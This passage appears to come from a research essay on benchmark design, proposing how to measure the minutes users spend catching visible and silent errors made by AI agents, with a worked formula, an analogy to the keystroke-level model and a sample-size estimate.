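A benchmark designer can run hundreds of tasks with a simulated user and a few dozen sessions with people. The two are most useful together if people work on a sample of the same tasks with the same agents. Some runs should contain a visible error and some a silent one. Others should contain no error, because users also spend time checking work that turns out to be correct.

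For each session, the study should record:

- when the error arose, when it first appeared on the user's screen, and when the user objected
- the whole screen, divided into activities that don't overlap, including work outside the agent's window
- which errors the user missed, and which correct work the user rejected
- the user's confidence before learning the answer, and a workload rating afterwards
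- performance on a second task, such as Chang and colleagues' arithmetic, to show what supervision costs the user's other work.

Eye tracking would help distinguish users who are watching the agent from those who only have its window open, but it is expensive, and a person can look at an error without recognising it. Counting the errors users miss is cheaper and more informative.

The human sessions can then supply the minutes that the simulation lacks. In its simplest form, the estimate for an agent is:

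expected minutes = Σ *n*ⱼ *t*ⱼ

Here *n*ⱼ is the average number of errors of type *j* per task in the simulated runs, and *t*ⱼ is the average time that people need to deal with one. In the invented example above, a visible error took 5.5 minutes to deal with and a silent one took 37, excluding time spent watching the agent. An agent with 2 visible and 0.2 silent errors per task would take up 2 × 5.5 + 0.2 × 37 = 18.4 minutes of the user's time. An agent with 1 visible and 0.5 silent errors would take up 24 minutes, although it makes fewer errors overall.

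This estimate resembles the keystroke-level model, a 1980 method that predicts how long a skilled person needs for a task by adding up standard times for each key press and pause. Hu and colleagues point out that such models assume a practised user who makes almost no errors. The estimate for agents has a similar weakness, because it assumes that the user finds every error. The designer should report missed errors alongside the minutes, include the time users spend searching correct work for errors, and test the prediction on tasks that were not used to set the times.

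Each participant should use every agent being compared, in varying order, because people differ widely in speed. Suppose the time difference between two agents has a standard deviation of 10 minutes across participants (another invented figure). With 25 participants, the 95% interval would extend about four minutes on either side of the average difference. That is precise enough to detect the 15-minute gap in the example, but not a two-minute one. Novices and experts would need separate estimates, because a novice may miss an error that an expert spots at once.
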